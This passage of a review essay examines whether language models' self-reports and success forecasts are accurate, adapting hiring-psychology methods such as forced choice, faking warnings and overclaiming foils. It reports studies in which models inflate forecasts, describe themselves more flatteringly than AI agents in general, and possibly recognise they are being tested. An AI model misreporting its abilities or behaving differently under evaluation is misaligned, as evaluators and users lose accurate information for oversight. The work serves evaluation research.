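| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B | Command-line tasks | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks | 80% | 42% | 38 |
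| GLM-5.2 | Harder command-line tasks | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | Harder command-line tasks | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Harder command-line tasks | 63% | 22% | 41 |

For an evaluator comparing models, ranking them correctly matters more than the average forecast error. On the software repairs, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest forecast and the lowest success rate. On both sets of command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-9B had a higher forecast than Tmax-9B but a lower success rate. An evaluator who chose between those two by forecast would have picked the worse model both times, much as an employer can pass over a better applicant for one who exaggerates more.

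Within a single model, the forecasts are more useful. All three models in Suvarna and colleagues' study lowered their forecasts on harder tasks by almost as much as their success rates fell. Someone who had measured how much a model usually overestimates its success could therefore subtract that amount from its forecasts. This would correct the average but not the individual forecasts. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each forecast an 88% chance of success. Qwen failed all 32 attempts, and GLM succeeded in 26.

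Seeing the finished work did not clearly help either. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, reviewers that saw a completed repair were slightly worse at telling successes from failures than copies of the model that had seen only the task, although the differences were small enough to be chance. A plausible-looking repair may reassure the reviewer. When the researchers instead asked for forecasts partway through the work, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so a model that sounds less sure is not necessarily judging its work better.

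Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by about the same amount, so a simple numerical correction would have worked at least as well. With the other two models, estimates fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, but with only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

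Models also mispredict how they will respond to a particular prompt. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a simple arithmetic problem, which both answered correctly. The researchers then added a short misleading statement to the problem and asked each model whether it would change the model's answer. Both models said no. Given the altered problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten.

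Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models on questions of this kind and compared each with a simple rule based on its usual behaviour. The comparison is necessary because a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases could be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. The models showed some limited skill beyond this. Further training improved it, but it is unclear whether it did so by giving the models special access to their own workings.

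### Whether a self-description is about the model

Even an accurate forecast may not be evidence of self-knowledge. A model that correctly predicts it will do worse on abstract algebra than on geography might be drawing on information about its own weaknesses, or only on the fact that AI models in general do worse on algebra. Barkan and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish these two explanations.

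In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations of model behaviour. One measured knowledge, and the others covered demographic bias, giving in to users, exploiting scoring rules, misusing tools, lying under pressure, breaking company policy, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They tested nine models from six developers and ran three leading models both with and without extended reasoning, for twelve versions in all.

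Each evaluation covers a range of situations, and the researchers measured how often the model behaved in a given way in each. In the test of giving in to users, for example, each situation was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed. The researchers then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measured ones. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions followed the differences between situations exactly. A model that gave the same answer for every situation scored 0.

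To test for self-knowledge, they asked the same questions again about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. If a model has special knowledge of itself, its predictions should be more accurate when the questions are about itself. The table shows the average correlations and lists the knowledge test separately because it comes closest to a test of ability.

| Source of the prediction | All evaluations | Knowledge test only |
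|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact items | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact items | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

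When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking the same question about AI agents in general gave 0.28, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models seem to have used the items to judge how AI systems usually behave, rather than drawing on self-knowledge.

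Other comparisons support this reading. A model's predictions about itself correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). When models saw records of their own past behaviour, their predictions improved to 0.19, but a different model that saw the same records reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the records. Models' predictions from the exact items added a little to what other models' behaviour already showed, but Blandfort and Pawar note that this could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

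A low correlation is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge when models have similar strengths and weaknesses. On the knowledge test, models mostly found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. On the policy test, the model-specific share was about 97%. The models' self-descriptions also predicted performance poorly there, although they saw only the start of a long interaction, which makes prediction harder.

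The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than their planned comparisons, but the pattern resembles what applicants do. It does not show that the models intend to mislead, since training on text that presents AI assistants favourably could have the same effect.

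Asking models which of two situations is more likely to produce the behaviour worked better than asking for a rate. The average correlation was 0.22 for comparisons and 0.04 for rates, and on the knowledge test the figures were 0.29 and 0.06. One likely reason is that a comparison doesn't require the model to report its own bad behaviour. When asked directly how often they would give in to users or misuse tools, models tended to answer "almost never" for every situation, so an evaluator couldn't see where the problems were. Comparing two situations may also be easier than estimating a percentage. But the advantage disappeared when the models saw the exact items, and questions about AI in general also worked better than direct self-report, so the comparisons may also reflect general knowledge. They are related to the forced-choice formats that psychologists use to reduce faking.

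Leading models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although the study could not rule out a small advantage. Some leading models never behaved badly in certain tests, so there was no bad behaviour for them to predict. The researchers could not tell whether those models were really safer or had recognised that they were being tested. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some of their predictions but also changed the behaviour, so their self-descriptions partly reflected how they had behaved before the training.

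Blandfort and Pawar recommend that evaluators who can't run a test directly ask about AI agents in general or look at how similar models have behaved. The second option is clearly better for judging ability, since other models' results on the knowledge test had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's own. But neither approach can show what is unusual about a particular model, which is often what an evaluator wants to know.

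### Giving human questionnaires to models

Researchers have also given models the personality questionnaires that psychologists use on people. The models usually give coherent answers, and some researchers have taken the scores as evidence of stable traits. Critics doubt that the questionnaires measure the same things in models as in people.

One reason is that models can identify what the questions measure. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models scored 0.94 on average at matching questions to traits, where 1 is perfect and guessing among five traits would give 0.2. When asked for answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.1 points, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

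Han and colleagues attribute this to contamination of the models' training data with the questionnaires, but their evidence for memorisation is weaker. When they asked models to reproduce particular questions, the results were on average no closer to the originals than a short definition of the trait would be. GPT-5 did much better and could fill in a missing key word 79% of the time. But a model can recognise that a question about being reserved measures extraversion without having memorised the questionnaire. Most people can too, which is also why applicants can fake their answers. New questions would therefore solve only part of the problem.

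*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with how they respond to ordinary users. The researchers took real requests for advice or opinions and measured how likely each model was to produce each of five possible replies. Earlier research on people had linked these replies to particular values and traits. For a given model, two questionnaires about the same values ranked those values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the questionnaires' correlation with the replies was only about 0.3. For personality traits, the questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other, and at 0.26 and 0.11 with the replies.

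People's questionnaire scores did help predict which of these replies they would identify with, so the replies and the questionnaires were at least partly measuring related things. When Song and colleagues reworded the questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent, which suggests that some of the apparent consistency came from recognising what each question was about. However, the study only tested replies that the researchers supplied, and a model's own replies might show a different pattern.

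The third line of criticism concerns how answers group together. People who agree with one statement about extraversion tend to agree with the others, and psychologists treat this pattern as evidence of an underlying trait. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three older GPT models. The people's answers grouped roughly as expected, though not perfectly. The answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not, and GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some statements every time, which made the analysis impossible for that model.

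This result depends on treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from many people. If a model is more like a single person, the variation between its answers may be mostly noise, and nobody would expect it to show the structure of human personality. Comparing many models avoids this problem.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire written for AI models. It covers habits such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and adding unnecessary disclaimers. The answers fell into five consistent groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was highly reliable by the usual statistical standards.

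Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was only 0.09. The ratings did carry some information, since their average correlation with ratings by other language models was 0.51. People agreed especially well about which models were guarded, but their ratings of guardedness did not correlate positively with the models' own. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

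Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 25 models. The questionnaire used concepts that fit models, so Contreras's result makes it harder to attribute the gap to ill-fitting human concepts. It also shows that consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. For example, a model could give the same flattering description of itself every time.

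Defenders of questionnaires can reply that answers don't have to be true to be useful. Choosing an answer is a kind of behaviour, and if it predicts something else the model does, an evaluator can use it without assuming that the model has a personality or insight into itself. Zeng and colleagues take this approach when they count a self-report as successful whenever it matches what the model does, whatever the reason. Employers do something similar with biographical questionnaires, giving credit for answers that have predicted good work in the past.

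This reply answers the objection that models may have no traits to measure, but it means that each use of a questionnaire needs its own evidence. Blandfort and Pawar cite several studies in which models' stated preferences predicted their behaviour in particular settings. In Contreras's much broader comparison, stated preferences mostly did not predict behaviour. Tett and Simonet's warning about applicants also applies here. Evaluators who don't know why certain answers predict behaviour can't tell when those answers will stop predicting it, and a new version of a model could describe itself differently but behave the same.

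## Forced choice, warnings and other curbs on inflated self-reports

Psychologists have tried several ways to stop applicants from inflating their answers. One of the most studied is *forced choice*, in which the respondent chooses between statements that look equally good. On a rating scale, an applicant can strongly agree both that they respect others and that they stay calm under pressure. With forced choice, they must pick the statement that describes them better, and if neither looks better to an employer, they have less to gain from faking.

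### How to build a forced-choice test

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a forced-choice test of the Big Five traits and gave it to language models. They started with 98 statements from a public questionnaire, each measuring one trait. To measure how good each statement sounds, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate 30 times, on a scale from 1 to 9, how desirable the characteristic is in an adult. They then averaged the ratings. As a check, both models also rated 100 adjectives that people had rated in an earlier study, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ratings.

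A program then searched for 30 pairs of statements that measured different traits but had almost the same desirability rating. It also balanced the test so that each trait appeared 12 times and each combination of two traits appeared three times. The ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most. One pair matches "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. Another matches "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) with "Dislike myself" (1.02). The respondent indicates on a seven-point scale which statement is more accurate and by how much.

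### Why counting choices doesn't work

The simplest way to score such a test is to give a trait one point whenever the respondent chooses its statement. Suppose a test has three pairs of statements, comparing conscientiousness with sociability, conscientiousness with calmness, and sociability with calmness. Ana is well above average on all three traits and Ben is well below. The table gives their true levels in standard deviations from the average and the points they earn.

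| | Conscientiousness | Sociability | Calmness | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's true level | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | |
| Ben's true level | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | |
| Ana's points | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben's points | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Both choose the conscientiousness statement twice and prefer sociability to calmness, so their scores are identical. Each of the three pairs is worth one point, so the total is always three. Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*. They show which of a person's traits are strongest, but not whether one person has more of a trait than another. The fixed total also distorts the correlations between traits, since a higher score on one trait leaves fewer points for the others. With five traits whose scores have equal variance, the correlations must average −0.25, even if the traits themselves are positively correlated.

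Okada and colleagues instead used *Thurstonian item response theory*, which treats each choice as a comparison between two hidden quantities called utilities. The utility of a statement is

μ = a × θ

Here θ is the respondent's level on the trait, and a is how strongly the statement reflects that trait. It is negative for statements that indicate a low level. The preference for the right-hand statement over the left-hand one depends on

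η = (μ_right − μ_left)/√2

The probability that the respondent answers k or higher on the seven-point scale is 1/(1 + e^−(η − κ)), where κ is the threshold for answer k on that pair. A program estimates the trait levels, strengths and thresholds together from everyone's answers.

The strengths make it possible to tell Ana from Ben. Suppose the left-hand statement is a strong sign of conscientiousness, with a = 1.5, and the right-hand one is a weak sign of sociability, with a = 0.5. Ana's utilities are 3.0 and 0.75, so she tends to prefer the left-hand statement. Ben's are −1.5 and −0.75, so he tends to prefer the right-hand one. But if the two strengths are equal, raising both traits by the same amount leaves η unchanged, so a test made up of such pairs gives almost no information about a person's overall level.

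One solution is to pair a flattering statement with an unflattering one. Ana and Ben would probably answer such a pair differently, but an applicant can easily see which answer looks better. In simulations, *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* found that long forced-choice tests with such mixed pairs yield much the same information as rating scales, including any socially desirable responding. A test designer therefore has to give up some resistance to faking to learn a person's overall level.

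### Results with applicants

Meta-analyses show that people can still fake forced-choice tests, but estimates of how much differ. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) found that forced-choice scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall under high stakes than under low stakes. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) used only studies with matched versions of a test in both formats. Faking raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations on forced choice and 0.75 on rating scales, so forced choice removed a little under half of the inflation.

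For the traits most desirable in the setting, the figures were 0.61 and 0.99. These figures are more relevant to hiring, because applicants gain most by inflating the traits a job calls for. Matching statements on general desirability does not prevent this inflation. In the test that Okada and colleagues built, "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" are both rated 9.00, but someone applying to manage construction projects could guess which the employer would prefer.

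Averaging across traits may explain some of the difference between 0.06 and 0.41. When scores have a fixed total, faking can raise conscientiousness only by lowering something else, so the average change across all traits is zero however much people fake. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, Martínez and Salgado (2021) found that faking raised conscientiousness scores by 1.27 standard deviations on ipsative tests but by only 0.49 on *quasi-ipsative* ones, whose scores need not add up to the same total for everyone. They also found less faking among real applicants than in experiments, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem.

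Reducing score inflation is useful only if the test still measures what it is meant to measure. Speer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between forced-choice and rating-scale scores. The two formats predicted performance about equally well overall, and forced choice predicted it better when people were faking.

The evidence on scoring is less clear. Martínez and Salgado describe one study in which item response theory raised validity coefficients by 0.09 on average, and another in which simple scoring worked better. In a small meta-analysis of a single test, with 611 people, the coefficient was 0.38 with simple scoring and zero with item response theory. Item response theory solves a mathematical problem, but it does not reliably improve predictions of job performance.

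### Results with language models

In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2024) gave four language models a job description, asked them for ideal answers to personality tests, and compared these with answers from students who had received similar instructions. GPT-4 performed best overall, on both forced choice and rating scales. The models are now very old, but the study shows that forced choice may offer little protection when a model has information about what the evaluator wants.

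*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on six models. Forced choice distinguished better between the models, and its results depended less on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. But Okada and colleagues point out that a model can still choose the better-looking statement unless researchers pair statements that look about equally good.

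Their own experiment used nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Since nobody knows a model's true personality, they invented 50 personas with known levels of the five traits and described each one in ordinary language. A model then answered as each persona under an honest instruction, to present itself as it really was, and a fake-good instruction, to make the best possible impression. The models answered the 30 pairs and rated the same 60 statements one at a time.

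For each model, trait and format, the researchers calculated the effect of the fake-good instruction as

d_z = mean(θ_fake − θ_honest)/SD(θ_fake − θ_honest)

Here θ_fake and θ_honest are the estimated trait levels of the same persona under the two instructions. The researchers reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive result always means a more flattering profile. They considered effects up to 0.2 negligible and those above 0.5 large enough to make a format unsuitable.

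| | Rating scales | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per questionnaire | 60 | 30 |
| Statistically significant shifts, out of 45 | 45 | 4 |
| Average shift across traits, for most models | Above 0.5 | 0.5 or below |
| Correlation with the personas' true traits | Often higher | At least 0.50 for most models |

Rating scales let every model improve its profile on all five traits. Forced choice greatly reduced the shift for every model, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat. The accuracy comparison is a little unfair to forced choice, which collected only half as many answers. However, the 41 non-significant shifts may not have been zero, because with 50 personas even an effect of about 0.25 would fall short of the usual threshold for significance.

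Okada and colleagues describe the rating-scale effects as comparable to those in people, but the numbers may not be on the same scale. d_z divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts, so it becomes very large when all the personas move by a similar amount. If the average shift is half a point and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.25, d_z is 2. Dividing the same shift by a typical standard deviation of one point between personas would give only 0.5.

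The way the test pairs its statements creates a more serious problem. Because the researchers matched them on desirability, the two statements in each pair are either both flattering or both unflattering, once neuroticism is reversed to become emotional stability. A faker who raises all five traits equally will therefore change answers only where the two statements differ in strength. On the rating scales, the models came close to raising all five traits equally. Their small shifts on forced choice may mean either that they could not fake or that the test could not detect the kind of faking they attempted.

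The accuracy results do not show whether the test measures the overall level of a persona's traits. Given the trait correlations the researchers used to create the personas, a test that measured the differences between a persona's traits perfectly, and their overall level not at all, could still reach an average correlation of about 0.74 with the true traits. A test could therefore reach correlations of 0.50 or more and still give Ana and Ben the same scores.

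The experiment is also weak evidence about how models describe themselves, because they were playing assigned characters and the researchers told them when to fake. Models can shift their answers without such an instruction. Okada and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models gave more socially desirable answers when they could detect that they were taking a personality test. It is also unclear whether the matching would work as well for other models, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the desirability ratings and were among the models tested.

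### Warning against faking

Employers can also warn applicants that they check for faking and reject people who do it. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Moon and colleagues (not the Moon who wrote *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*) estimated that such warnings reduce faking by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. That would offset less than half of the 0.75 rise that Speer and colleagues found on rating scales.

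The type of warning seems to matter. In *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment* (2023), Feeney, Goffin and colleagues asked 466 trainees in the Canadian Armed Forces to take a personality test as if they were applying to join. One group received no warning. A second received the usual short warning that recruiters would verify answers and could disqualify dishonest applicants. A third learned that the test contained items for detecting fakers, that recruiters could call their references, and that they might have to defend each answer to an officer. A fourth read that faking would show during training and could harm their careers, and a fifth had to imagine a deadly attack that a badly placed recruit had failed to prevent.

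| Warning | Conscientiousness (1 to 5) | Most flattering answers, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 | 14.2 |
| Usual short warning | 3.80 | 11.3 |
| Immediate checks | 3.58 | 7.9 |
| Later consequences | 3.76 | 12.4 |
| Moral appeal | 3.74 | 11.7 |

Only the warning about immediate checks clearly worked. It lowered conscientiousness scores by about 0.4 standard deviations and nearly halved the number of extreme answers, although its effect on extreme answers was not significantly larger than the usual warning's. It had no significant effect on extraversion or emotional stability scores. The trainees had nothing at stake. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each warning, so differences between classes could have affected the results.

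The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the group without a warning. In one passage these trainees pretend to be applicants like everyone else, and in another they skip the role-play and answer honestly. If the second account is right, the trainees who expected immediate checks described themselves as less conscientious than the honest group did, so the warning would have made them too modest.

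A language model may not have a stake in the result comparable to a job applicant's. A warning might still change its answers, because models respond to the wording of prompts, but it could make the model more modest about everything, including tasks it can do. The warning could also signal that the conversation is a test. No one seems to have tried a hiring-style warning on a model's claims about its abilities. The closest evidence comes from prompts that state a penalty for wrong answers, and models only partly adjust their answers to the penalty.

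Testing a warning would be fairly easy. An evaluator could ask a model to forecast its success on a set of tasks, with and without the warning, then have it attempt them all. A useful warning would lower the model's forecasts more for tasks it fails than for tasks it completes.

### Lie scales and response times

Some questionnaires try to detect faking instead of preventing it. A *lie scale* contains statements that sound admirable but are true of almost no one, such as "I have never been late for an appointment." Someone who agrees with many of them is probably exaggerating elsewhere too. But a few people really are that punctual, and they may be the people an employer wants. Feeney and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with counting extreme answers, which can make a truly conscientious applicant look like a faker.

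These statements make even less sense for a language model, which can truthfully say that it has never been late or stolen office supplies. A lie scale for models would need claims that are false of nearly every model, such as "I never make arithmetic mistakes." Researchers would also have to show that models that agree with these claims overstate their abilities on other tasks. No such study seems to exist. A related method asks about invented terms, so any claim to know them is false.

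Response times may also help detect faking, but faking can make people answer either faster or slower. Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, analysed answers from 1,824 applicants for police training in Germany. Their statistical model sorted the answers into three kinds, based on what each applicant answered and how long it took.

| Kind of answer | Estimated share | Median time |
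|---|---|---|
| Honest | 49% | 5.9 seconds |
| Honest at first, then adjusted to look better | 26% | 6.5 seconds |
| Based only on what looks good | 26% | 4.7 seconds |

Applicants who recall the truth and then improve on it seem to need extra time, while those who ignore the truth can answer quickly, so a single response-time cut-off would miss one group or the other. However, nobody knew which applicants were honest, and Seitz and Ulitzsch's model assumes that adjusted answers take longer than honest ones. On simulated data, where the right classification was known, their method classified 63% of individual answers correctly, compared with 59% without response times. They advise caution in judging single answers.

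Response-time methods don't carry over easily to language models. A model's response time depends on the hardware, how many other people are using it, and the length of the answer. A model that answers with a single number, without reasoning first, does about the same amount of computation whether or not the number is accurate. The length of its reasoning might be a better counterpart to human response time, but a long chain of reasoning could reflect a hard question as easily as an inflated answer. There seems to be no evidence yet that either measure detects bluffing.

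### A forced-choice question about ability

Forced choice is easier to adapt than the other methods, because an evaluator can ask about tasks instead of personality. For example, a question might ask which of these two tasks the model is more likely to complete correctly at the first attempt:

- Find and fix the error that makes a Python program miscount days in leap years.
- Find the entry that makes a company's accounts disagree with its bank statement.

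To build such a question, the evaluator would have people or several models rate how impressive each task sounds, then pair tasks from different fields that have similar ratings. This removes the simplest way to show off, which is to claim every ability. The evaluator should also ask each question with the tasks in both orders, because some models favour an option for its position. An answer that changes with the order is weak evidence about the tasks.

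To validate the question, the evaluator has the model attempt both tasks. Suppose it fixes the program in 14 of 20 attempts and finds the accounting entry in 8 of 20. The model was then probably right to choose the program, although the difference of 30 percentage points is only about twice its standard error. Pairs with closer success rates would need many more attempts. Over a large set of pairs, the evaluator can count how often the model chose the task it was better at and compare that with the 50% expected from guessing.

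However, Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that a model's choices may reflect only which tasks are hard for AI systems in general, which could be enough to beat chance. The evaluator should therefore check whether the choices predict the model's results better than other models' success rates do, and better than its answers about AI systems in general. Repeating the questions with an instruction to appear as capable as possible would also help. If the choices then become less accurate, the format has not removed the opportunity to bluff.

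Even a well-validated forced-choice question measures only relative ability. A model that succeeds on the two tasks 70% and 40% of the time should give the same answer as one that succeeds 7% and 4% of the time. An evaluator could estimate the overall level by asking whether the model is more likely to complete a task or to win a lottery with a 50% chance, but a model that overestimates itself will choose the task too often, which brings back the inflation that forced choice was supposed to remove. It is safer to run a sample of the tasks to find the overall level, and to use the comparisons only to judge which of the remaining tasks are likely to be harder.

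## Questions about things that do not exist

Forced choice and warnings are meant to stop people from inflating their answers. Another approach is to detect inflation by asking about *foils*, which are plausible but invented items, such as a technique, an official form or a historical event. Any claim to know a foil is false, and making such a claim is called *overclaiming*.

### From invented skills to the overclaiming technique

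The word "overclaiming" comes from a 1972 consumer survey in which Phillips and Clancy asked people how familiar they were with items that did not exist. In *Inflation Bias in Self-Assessment Examinations* (1984), an early use of the method in hiring, Anderson, Warner and Spencer hid invented items among questions about applicants' skills and experience. *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) reviews this research and reports that people who claimed the invented items did worse on objective performance tests.

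Levashina, Morgeson and Campion found a similar pattern in a much larger study, *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well*. They added three foils to a questionnaire for 17,368 candidates for entry-level professional jobs with the US government. These items covered how often candidates had requested information with Form INTL-453, how often they had solved a budget problem with the Wentzel Technique, and to what extent they had used Johnson's Dyadic Approach to avoid conflict in teams. Five experts in the job reviewed the items, and the researchers searched for the names on Google and Wikipedia. Candidates knew that the employer might verify their answers, but 24% claimed experience with at least one foil.

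The table shows their average scores, on scales with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The questionnaire score leaves out the foils.

| Foils claimed | Share of candidates | Questionnaire | Job knowledge test | Verbal ability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 98.9 | 100.9 | 101.1 |
| One | 16% | 102.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Two | 7% | 105.3 | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Three | 1% | 108.2 | 89.4 | 83.6 |

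Candidates who claimed more foils looked more experienced on the questionnaire but knew less when tested. An employer who relied on the questionnaire would have favoured those who knew less.

Levashina and colleagues treat every claim as faking. They read the explanations of 50 candidates who said they used the Wentzel Technique often or very often. Of these, 44% left the explanation blank and 14% indicated they didn't know the technique. One wrote, "Don't know what the technique is, but have most likely used it often." That answer looks like bluffing, but some of the other claims may be honest mistakes. Only 2% of candidates claimed the numbered form, while 21% claimed Johnson's Dyadic Approach, which someone might take to mean settling disputes in pairs. Candidates with weak verbal skills may also have misread the questions.

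### Separating knowledge from readiness to claim it

A count of claimed foils ignores everything a person says about the real items. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, use both. Their questionnaire lists 150 names, events, books, scientific terms and the like, of which 30 are foils, and people rate how familiar each one is from 0 to 6. A claim to know a real item is a *hit*, and a claim to know a foil is a *false alarm*. If H is the share of real items a person claims and F is the share of foils, two figures summarise the answers:

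d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution falls, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The figure d′ measures *sensitivity*, or how well the person tells real items from foils, and c measures *bias*, or how readily the person claims to know things.

Both formulas come from a simple model of how people answer. Each item feels familiar to some degree, and the person claims to know it if its familiarity exceeds a cut-off. Familiarity varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of d′/2 for real items and −d′/2 for foils. If the cut-off is at c, then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

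Suppose two models answer such a questionnaire.

| | Real items claimed | Foils claimed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Model B | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | +0.38 |

The models are equally good at telling real items from foils, but A has a lower cut-off, so it claims more of both. An evaluator who looked only at the real items would think A knew more, and one who looked only at the foils would prefer B.

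Simple subtraction would also give the two models equal scores, at 60 percentage points each. A third model that claimed 99% of the real items and 39% of the foils would have the same difference but a d′ of 2.61. It is hard to claim nearly every real item without also claiming most of the foils, and d′ is higher for a model that manages it.

The formulas fail when a model claims all the real items or none of the foils, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of claims and 1 to the number of items, separately for real items and foils. With 120 real items and 30 foils, a model that claims every real item and no foils then gets a d′ of about 4.8 and a c of −0.25. This apparent bias arises because there are more real items than foils, so an evaluator should use equal numbers if perfect scores are likely.

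Paulhus and colleagues calculated both figures at each of the six cut-offs on their rating scale, then averaged each figure across the cut-offs. They reversed the sign of c so that a higher score means more claiming. In their first study, 137 students claimed 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils when any rating above 0 counted as a claim. Students with a higher d′ did better on an IQ test, with a standardised coefficient of 0.52. That is strong for a questionnaire, since Paulhus and Harms (2004) cite a review in which self-reports of intelligence rarely had validities above 0.25 in student samples.

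Students with a higher bias score were more narcissistic and scored higher on a scale of self-deceptive enhancement, but not on a scale of deliberate impression management. Overclaiming when nothing is at stake therefore seems to reflect what people believe about themselves more than an attempt to deceive. Faulty memory may also cause overclaiming, when an invented name resembles something the person has come across.

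People also adjust their claims to the situation. In a second study, telling students that some items did not exist lowered their bias scores. In a third, all the students knew that some items did not exist, but asking them to make a good impression still raised their bias scores.

### Whether overclaiming identifies fakers

Evidence is mixed on whether overclaiming reveals which applicants are faking. Bing and colleagues (2011) found that it did, but Feeney and Goffin (2015) found only a very weak relationship with inflated personality scores, and almost none with people's own admissions of faking. Dunlop and colleagues also list two later studies that offer little support, Ludeke and Makransky (2016) and Müller and Moshagen (2018). Dunlop and colleagues suggest that the first two results differ because of the subject matter of the questions. Both studies used academic foils, but Bing's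 participants were applying to a university and Feeney and Goffin's to a shop, where claiming academic knowledge would gain them little.

To test this, they asked 252 adults to answer once honestly and once as if applying for a job as an accounts clerk. Overclaiming rose by 0.75 standard deviations on topics relevant to the job and by 0.43 on irrelevant ones. In the application condition, people who overclaimed more also inflated their personality scores more, with a correlation of 0.39 for relevant topics and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Even 0.39 is a weak basis for judging individuals, because of two applicants picked at random, the one who overclaims more would also inflate more only about 63% of the time.

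The results for real applicants are weaker. Among 519 people applying to be firefighters in Western Australia, overclaiming on firefighting topics correlated at between 0.10 and 0.25 with possible signs of faking, such as extreme answers and self-promotion in interviews. These applicants never answered under honest conditions, so nobody knows how much any of them faked.

In a third study, Dunlop and colleagues invited online workers to apply for a well-paid task writing opinions on political proposals, gave them a questionnaire about political knowledge, and then hired everyone. On the job, the workers earned an extra dollar for each opinion but were supposed to say when they didn't know enough to give one. Those who had overclaimed more on the questionnaire were more likely to give an opinion on a nonsensical proposal. This partly repeats the original test, since giving an opinion about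 something invented is also a kind of overclaiming.

Judges rated the opinions that workers wrote on four obscure but real proposals. Overclaimers' opinions were no worse than other people's, but workers with higher sensitivity (d′) wrote better ones. In this study, bias helped to predict who would bluff again, but the results on quality are more useful for evaluating ability.

### Chatbots and the human questionnaire

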